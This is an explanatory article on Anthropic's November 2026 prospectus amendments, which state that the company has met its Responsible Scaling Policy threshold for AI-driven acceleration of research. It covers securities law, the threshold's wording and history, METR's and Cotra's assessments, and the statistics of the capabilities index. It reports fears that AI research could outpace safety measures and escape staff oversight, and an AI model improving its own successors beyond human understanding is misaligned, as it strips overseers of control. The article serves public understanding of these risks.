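# Anthropic's November 2026 warning that AI progress may dramatically accelerate

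## What Anthropic told investors in November 2026

In early November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, warned prospective investors in its initial public offering that AI might soon dramatically speed up the company's research. In the 2 November version of the offering documents, Anthropic wrote that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November, it revised the passage and reported that it had met the definition, based on what it expected of future models.

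*Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report on the sentence the same evening, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quoted it the next day in a long account of the company's finances. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) subtitled *AI #193*, the 5 November issue of his weekly AI newsletter, "Progress May Dramatically Accelerate". He put the sentence in the opening lines and called it "highly scary" to find in such a document. He remarked on how little attention it had received, guessed that people were busy with the US midterm elections, and expected it to get more attention soon.

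### The company, its safety policy and AI research by AI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, and that the company had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

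The phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safety measures and reports. It describes what can be called the acceleration threshold, the point at which AI models improve roughly twice as fast as before and AI itself is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

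The policy has such a threshold because AI models now take part in AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of choosing ideas, writing code, running trial training runs and interpreting the results to produce new models. A model that speeds up this work brings its successor forward, and a more capable successor may speed it up again. The end point of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at doing so than the last.

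According to Hunt, Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that its growing use of AI in research could advance its models' capabilities faster than it could develop matching safety, security and alignment measures. (Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.) The company also warned that its staff might no longer be able to follow what its AI systems were doing on its behalf.

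Outsiders see little of the evidence on how fast a laboratory's research is moving, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read an unredacted internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It published its own assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

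### How the wording changed

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it sells shares to the American public. Amended versions are labeled S-1/A. Its main part is the prospectus, which prospective buyers read, and the company may not complete any sale until the registration takes effect. Anthropic (2026) announced its first filing on 26 October in a notice of a few paragraphs about only the planned listing. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November and *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November. Both amendments are on the SEC's website under registration number 333-299633.

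Anthropic's October filing already listed recursive self-improvement as a risk. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the filing on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, counted nine warnings about safety. Six concerned AI itself, including recursive self-improvement, weapons development, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Over the next fifteen days, Anthropic changed how close it said the danger was. Zinner (2026) compared the three texts line by line in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter piece with a byline shared with a bot.

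| Version | On noticing an acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October (S-1) | Anthropic "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after the fact | No warning that Anthropic was about to meet it |
| 2 November (Amendment No. 1) | Adds that Anthropic had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, but has designated no current model as exceeding it |
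| 10 November (Amendment No. 2) | Keeps the admission about the past | Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold; the line about current models is gone |

The October text said that Anthropic's research might speed up without the company realising it in time. On 2 November the company conceded that this had already happened at least once, but didn't say when or by how much. The concession matters because a policy of acting when progress accelerates works only if somebody notices the acceleration. Anthropic partly explained the difficulty in the filing, writing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score, for instance, is available only once a model exists, after the research that produced it is over.

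The same amendment introduced the word "imminently". Anthropic also said in it, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold", and added that it was still assessing the underlying data. Hunt also reports that the company was considering changes to the RSP meant to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models. A reader on 2 November would therefore have understood Anthropic's position to be that its existing models did not exceed the threshold but its next ones might.

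By 10 November Anthropic had replaced the reassurance with a statement that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It also said that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow, and it kept the statement that it was still assessing the data.

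The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical and safety report that accompanied the company's newest model, is dated 9 November, a day before the amendment. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This seems to contradict the amendment, but Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. That reading fits the wording of the amendment. It also means that "we have met this threshold" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because Anthropic was forecasting that its pace would qualify and had not observed a model that doubled the pace of progress.

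### What the law requires of a risk warning

The passage is in the prospectus's "Risk Factors" section, which every company that sells shares to the US public has to write. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the contents of filings, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A factor is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important. The SEC discourages generic risks that any company could list, and a company that includes them must put them at the end of the section under a separate heading.

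Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors who bought shares registered in the offering sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forward-looking statements, but it excluded initial public offerings.

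Companies can get into trouble when their risk factors describe something that has already happened as a possibility. For example, "a breach could harm our business" implies that no serious breach has yet occurred. If the company knows of one, the sentence may mislead even if each word is accurate.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made this point in two rulings. *In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned a software flaw in Google+, Google's social network at the time. In March 2018, Google staff found that the flaw had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers over about three years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had earlier warned investors that security failures could damage its business. In its quarterly reports that April and July, it said its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the flaw. A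 lower court dismissed the investors' suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived the main claims, reasoning that a warning can mislead if it presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that third parties might misuse its users' data. Investors alleged that it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that it had no reason to expect the episode to harm its business. The majority held that the warning could still mislead, regardless of how much harm followed, because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but then dismissed the case without deciding it, so the ruling stands in the Ninth Circuit. Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*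 (2015), an opinion that does not bind later panels, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that readers take a risk factor as a statement about the future and do not infer from it what has or has not already happened.

Both Ninth Circuit cases concerned periodic reports by companies that were already publicly traded, and the investors sued under an anti-fraud rule that requires proof of intent or recklessness. Anthropic was more exposed because a buyer suing over a registration statement does not have to prove either.

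In light of those rulings, the edit of 2 November looks like a standard correction. If Anthropic had already missed a significant acceleration, the October wording, "We may not identify a significant acceleration", had the same defect as Alphabet's because it presented as hypothetical something that had already happened. The edit of 10 November fits the pattern too. Once the company had determined that it met the threshold, it could hardly keep telling investors that it "may" do so. METR's assessment, in which outside experts called a crossing in July plausible, had also been published by then, which would have made the conditional wording harder to defend. The order of events is consistent with lawyers or METR having prompted the changes, but nobody outside the company has shown that they did.

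### Whether the warning is boilerplate or marketing

The November warning is easy to discount, because companies fill prospectuses with alarming possibilities when a warning costs little and an omission may cost a great deal. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* puts Anthropic's risk disclosures at more than 90 pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that was nearly a third of the document and an unusual amount of attention to the subject. The disclosures already included the statement that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading published on 28 October, described such documents as mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he added that "the parts that count still count".

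The passage on acceleration, however, differs from boilerplate in two ways. A boilerplate warning, such as one about competition or the loss of key staff, would fit almost any technology company, but Anthropic's sentence refers to a defined test in its own published policy. Boilerplate also tends to stay the same between versions. Rijo found that much of the October filing was unchanged in the first amendment, including the governance structure, the list of 22 underwriters and the customer counts. Anthropic changed this passage twice in fifteen days, each time presenting acceleration less as a possibility and more as a fact.

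Rijo explains that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. Anthropic's added the third quarter's results, which did not in itself require a new statement about recursive self-improvement. SEC staff may have asked for one, but outsiders could not check in November because the agency releases its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect.

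The suspicion that the warning was marketing is harder to dismiss. A risk factor usually describes something that would make a company's shares worth less, but investors may expect faster AI research to bring better products sooner and a lead over competitors. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that "closing the loop", by which he meant recursive self-improvement, was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve it. On that reading, Anthropic presented the same development as both a risk and the reason to buy its shares. The amendment containing the 10 November determination was also the first to price the shares, at $70 to $78 each for 825 million shares, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

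Critics had made the same accusation in June 2026, when Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement and proposed that the world should have the option of slowing frontier AI development. They saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back competitors. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported the charge that Anthropic was playing up the danger so that regulators would restrict its rivals, especially open-source developers. One market commentator paraphrased the message as a plea to let Anthropic stay ahead. Others thought the company was sincere, at least in part. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed that an AI laboratory is rarely a single actor, because marketers and lawyers work alongside researchers pursuing the next model and people who are sincerely worried about where it leads.

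Mollick's point applies well to a prospectus, which lawyers, executives and bankers all help write. But the passage would be an odd advertisement. Anthropic attached no figure to the acceleration and named no product that would come of it. It also admitted that it had failed to notice its own progress speeding up in the past, which a company would not say to look competent. Nor did it publicise the determination elsewhere. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than it seems, because securities law discourages a company from promoting itself outside the prospectus while an offering is pending.

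Contrary to the charge of hype, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the October filing to sound like a normal company. He pointed out that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence that ABC News quotes on the subject does begin "Concerns have been raised", and it lists the company's own staff as one of several groups that raised them. The November edits are more direct because Anthropic speaks for itself in them.

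The law helps to settle part of the dispute. A company that says it has "made a determination" is stating a fact about what it did, and if the statement is false, anyone who bought in the offering and lost money could sue. The judgement it reached is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement does not become a false statement merely because it turns out wrong. An issuer can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis of its opinion and a reasonable investor would find the opinion misleading without them. Anthropic therefore had good reason not to invent the determination and to say, as it did, that the determination rested on expectations. The underwriters could also be sued, so they had reason to ask what the determination was based on.

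This is strong evidence that Anthropic reached the conclusion it reported, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct. Investors sue companies for hiding bad news, but seldom for warning of something that never happened, so a cautious lawyer will generally prefer the stronger warning. That legal pressure explains why a company would disclose a determination it had made, but not why Anthropic made this one when, by its own account, no current model had crossed the threshold.

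The complaint that the warning binds nobody is mostly right. Anthropic did not promise in this risk factor to slow down, and the disclosure gives shareholders no right to demand that it do so. Buyers of the new shares would have little influence by other means. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the outcome, elects most of the board. Any duties that follow from meeting the threshold come from the RSP, which Anthropic wrote and can change.

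Investors also had little information to judge the forecast by. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers move faster.

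## What counts as dramatically accelerated progress

The November filings refer to a definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy sets a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains", which Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. Its models might become able to do the work of its entire research staff (the replacement test), or AI progress as a whole might double in speed for reasons that probably involve automated research (the rate test). The warning to investors concerned the rate test.

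The broader threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it checks only AI research, partly because models are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to assess. Much faster AI research could also very quickly bring about the dangers in all the other fields.

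### Replacing the research staff

Anthropic's models pass the replacement test if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. An AI workforce that cost four times as much as the human one would therefore pass.

According to Anthropic, none of its models had come close by November 2026. It reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below them in September, and reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. METR (2026), which recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

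The replacement test is hard to pass because it covers the whole job, including the parts that models do worst. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests by METR and the research group Epoch AI before the model's release in April. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while its predecessor rediscovered two. But it judged the quality of ideas poorly, had trouble testing hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. A laboratory with such a model still needs its senior researchers, though it may work much faster.

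The main reason to have a rate test as well is that people and models working together could speed up AI research a great deal even if no model could replace the people. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed but objected that a substantial acceleration could add to the danger well before full automation. It also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning evidence that would show a change in pace early.

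### The rate test, clause by clause

The rate test requires progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", meaning the overall ability of AI models, to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to AI research. A leap in coding alone would not be enough. At double the earlier speed, or baseline rate, one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. The present rate divided by the baseline rate is the acceleration factor, which here must be 2.

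Anthropic illustrates the arithmetic with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If training compute and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in a single year. An 18-fold increase, twice the normal year's multiple, would be well short of twice the rate because progress compounds.

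Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. Anthropic has to estimate this rate because nobody can observe it. The second is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions. The policy gives no dates for either baseline and does not define a generation.

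Applying both baselines makes a difference. Suppose that good ideas become scarcer and growth in computing power slows, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old speed, but help from AI restores it. AI would then have doubled the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, but models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic added a note to version 3.4 explaining that it would not count this case. The same obstacles might keep offsetting the help from AI, so there would be good reason to expect steady progress rather than a take-off. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

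Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling to meet the test. If only observed doublings counted, the company would have to rely on the lagging indicators mentioned in its filing. But the policy sets no time limit or confidence level for the expectation. Expecting a doubling from the next model would fit the wording, and so would expecting one from a model three years away, although the purpose of an early warning suggests a timeframe closer to the first.

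For the doubling to count, it must also be "plausible" that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Plausibility is a low bar, and probably a sensible one, since Anthropic cannot rerun the past year without AI. This standard also allows the evidence about the cause of an acceleration to be much weaker than the evidence that there is one.

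Finally, the trend in AI progress must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. This clause is meant for a process in which better models lead to faster research, which in turn leads to better models. Suppose AI took over one routine step of the work, such as fixing failed training runs, and this permanently doubled the pace of research but left nothing more to gain. The test would not be satisfied, even though AI had caused the speedup.

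None of this works automatically. Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, so the verdict is the company's own.

### How the threshold changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but none for AI research. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reduced the self-copying threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI R&D. It added the new threshold because AI that advanced its own development could outpace the company's ability to assess new risks, and because this could be an early sign that AI would automate research in other fields too.

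Anthropic's earlier threshold combined early forms of both tests. A model would meet it if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split these into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration. It defined the acceleration as two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 average rate in a single year, "observed or projected". It put that average at about a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. Because the threshold depended only on the size of the increase, a developer could in principle have reached it by buying enough computers.

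The entry-level test was the first that Anthropic found hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. The current policy has no entry-level test for AI research and sets a much higher threshold, which a model meets only if it can substitute for the whole research staff.

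Anthropic then revised the rate test twice. Version 3.0 had referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that models improved twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant how fast models improved. In July, version 3.4 excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown.

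A company invites suspicion when it redefines a threshold as it gets closer to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August report, found the new wording "harder to parse but fine". But he expects that if a model technically crosses one of Anthropic's lines and seems harmless, the company will change the line or otherwise ignore the event, and he thinks the bar for rewriting a rule in response to a pending event should be much higher. The history of the entry-level test supports him, since Anthropic dropped it just when it was becoming hard to show that its models fell short of it. The later changes to the rate test look less self-serving, because although they made the test harder to meet, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the last of them. The 2025 wording also already included "projected", so the provision for forecasts was not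 a late addition.

### Four hard cases

**A doubling of progress caused by faster growth in compute does not count.** In Anthropic's example, compute and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), which compute alone could deliver only by growing 27-fold (27 × 3 = 81). Models would then be improving twice as fast, but not because of automated research, even if the company had bought the computers with money its AI products earned. If compute keeps tripling, automation has to raise software efficiency 27-fold in a year, which is three years of normal software progress.

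**Researchers work twice as fast but progress does not double.** This does not count either. Researchers' time is only one input to a new model, and Anthropic warns in a footnote that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". The April system card for Mythos Preview gives a real example. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic estimated its staff's productivity gain at about fourfold but did not think progress had sped up as much. Some staff also credited the model with large research gains in the weeks after they began using it, but these claims did not hold up when the company investigated.

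**One large model jumps ahead of the trend.** Mythos Preview is also an example of this, because it improved on earlier models by more than the trend predicted. Anthropic decided that the model did not meet the threshold because it could trace the improvement to particular advances by human researchers. A single jump usually fails the last clause too, because it is not a trend that can be expected to steepen.

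The three-generation requirement applies to the historical baseline, so one exceptional model cannot set the record that later progress has to double. Anthropic does not say how long the doubled rate must last. A jump followed by several more fast generations could therefore count, if AI had plausibly become the reason the pace continued.

**Anthropic forecasts a doubling but has not seen one.** This counts if the company really expects the doubling and the other conditions hold. Anthropic described this situation on 10 November, a day after it judged in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

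The two judgements could differ because a rate of progress describes a series of models rather than a single one. A model's test scores can show whether models up to that point have been improving faster, but they measure only past progress, as *Section 2* noted of the Mythos Preview figures. A new model's score reflects research that people did with the help of older models, so whatever Mythos 5.2 adds to the speed of research will show up in its successors. Anthropic may also well have known more about what would follow Mythos 5.2 by the time it filed the amendment, since METR had recorded its observations of a snapshot of the model by 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier.

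A forecast of a doubling was not far above the estimates already published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traced estimates of the acceleration over about six weeks, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card and about 1.9 in METR's assessment, which included unreleased models. Part of that rise came from better data, so it does not accurately measure how fast the acceleration itself was growing.

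The two statements are therefore compatible, but the card was still incomplete. If Anthropic already expected future models to double the pace when it published the card, the threshold was met under its own policy, regardless of what Mythos 5.2 had done. Someone who read only the card would have thought the opposite. Zinner found one hint of the wider question in the card, a promise "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's other decisions about the model's risk level but objected to this one, under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He pointed out that METR had estimated a factor of about 1.9 only days before.

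### Ajeya Cotra's claim that the line was already behind Anthropic

On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced its determination, Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic and had seen only the public version of the results. She compared the policy with two findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted.

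She is right only if the doubling is real, which is the hardest condition to establish. "About twice" is a central estimate, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's results range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas the policy is about capabilities as a whole. The policy also has no margin of error. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for mid-July from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public "not yet by a factor of 2" but wrote in the private version that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. The measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

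The answer also depends on whose progress counts. According to Lorica, METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. In 2025, Anthropic tied the threshold to the world's most capable model, whoever made it. The current wording, "AI aggregate capabilities", could refer to Anthropic's own models or to the whole field. Cotra's claim depends on the first reading, which fits a policy meant to detect whether one company's research is accelerating itself, but the text is ambiguous.

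It is also unclear which pace should serve as the baseline. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident the 2025 speed-up came from causes other than AI, and METR thought that other factors had probably mattered more late that year. If people alone could have kept up the faster pace for three generations, that pace would become the record, and Anthropic would have to double it again. Cotra can reply that people probably could not have kept it up, since METR credits AI with most of the continuing acceleration and Anthropic called its models "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". On that account, the human contribution was too brief to count as extended progress. However, METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so nobody outside the investigation, including Cotra, could check them.

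The remaining clauses are easier for her. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the overall factor is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have produced a factor of about 1.8. That is less than a doubling, but AI only has to be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which supports the clause about the trend.

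Cotra's reading is therefore a reasonable application of the policy to METR's central estimates, as long as only Anthropic's own models count. She claimed that the doubling had already happened, though an expected doubling would have been enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic relied on such an expectation on 10 November, so it agreed with her that the threshold was met but did not confirm that the doubling had already happened.

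## How the pace of progress is measured

To compare one year's improvement in its models with another's, Anthropic uses a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) of different difficulty into one score per model. A single benchmark registers progress only over a limited range, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100 per cent. To find out whether its models are improving twice as fast as before, Anthropic plots the index scores against time and compares how steeply they rise before and after a chosen date.

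### One scale for models and tests

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic based its own index on it. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who took different tests. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, both on the same scale, by finding the values that best reproduce the actual scores.

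Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that the group built. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

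When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the probability is one half. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 would score about 12 per cent, one at 140 would score 50 per cent, and one at 150 would score about 88 per cent.

This method can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, because models between them share some benchmarks with each. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores follow from those two anchors and the S-shaped curve. "Twice as fast" therefore assumes that a point gained near 160 represents as much progress as a point gained near 130, which nothing outside the index guarantees.

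### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses the same method on different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined these with Epoch AI's public data, but few models have been tested on both sets of benchmarks, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. Anthropic renamed its index a day after publication to distinguish it from the public one, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

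In a spring 2026 essay, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd counted 37 benchmarks in Epoch AI's public index. He couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Anthropic's index. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and more "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through a long job by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's.

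In its first published scores, Anthropic also mistakenly gave the value of 130 to the later of the two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, from the newsletter abstatisticalconsulting, reports that the company corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The error made individual scores too high, but it should not have affected the acceleration factor, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes in the same proportion.

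The measured pace of progress depends on models' dates as well as their scores. Outsiders usually date a model by its public release. Brinsa explains that METR, in its work on Anthropic's data, instead used the day a model became available to most of the company's employees. This allows the timeline to include unreleased models. It also suits the acceleration threshold better, because a model can start speeding up research as soon as researchers have it.

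### Dividing one slope by another

The acceleration factor is the slope of the recent scores divided by the slope of the earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose a developer's best models score 100 in month 0, 116 in month 12, 124 in month 18, 129 in month 21 and 140 in month 24. A real analysis fits a line to all the points in a period, but to keep the arithmetic simple, each line below joins only the first and last.

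With a break at month 18, the developer gained 24 points in the first year and a half, or 16 a year. It then gained 16 points in half a year, or 32 a year. The factor is 32 ÷ 16, or 2. Other reasonable choices give other answers:

| Choice | Points a year before the break | Points a year after it | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at month 18 | 16 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Break at month 12 | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
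| Break at month 21 | 16.6 | 44 | 2.7 |
| Break at month 18, without the last model | 16 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Break at month 18, last model dated a month later | 16 | 27.4 | 1.7 |

The earlier slope hardly changes. Almost all the variation comes from the recent period, which is short and contains few models, so each one has a large influence.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview also depended on where the company broke the trend, and it tried three models. Breaking it at Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a factor of 2.00, with the slope rising from 14.8 to 29.6 points a year, and breaking it at Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1.86. Breaking it at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, gave 4.28, because the recent slope of 67.4 points a year depended on a single jump. Two of the three results reached a factor of 2, but Anthropic did not count the jump because it credited it to human researchers.

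Anthropic calculates the ratio only from models that set a new record. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that adding that model therefore left the ratios unchanged. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The rule is sensible, because a cheaper, weaker model doesn't mean that progress has slowed. However, under this rule, a long period without a new record doesn't affect the ratio until the next record is set.

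Someone who chooses the breakpoint in a trend after seeing the scores can mistake noise for an acceleration. Epoch AI guarded against this in April by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models, and whether leaving out some of the data changed how the curves ranked. On three of its four measures of capability, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast.

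That earlier acceleration began in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. A new training method can evidently double an index's slope without automation, so a high factor alone cannot show that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI also found that several other curves fitted almost as well, and concluded that it could not give a precise growth rate.

### Anthropic's readings in 2026

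Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) made little public use of the index. To assess whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a probability below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would have given the same answer. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said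 so. METR also thought that the survey's title and introduction might have encouraged staff to give low answers.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. METR's own tests supported that conclusion, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field. METR suggested tracking the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the company's research spending as leading indicators.

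By August, Anthropic had such an indicator, but the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) said only that the factor was below 2. That could mean 1.2 or the 1.97 that METR derived from a leading indicator in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and the company thought the true value was more likely to be lower than higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about how close they were to the warning line.

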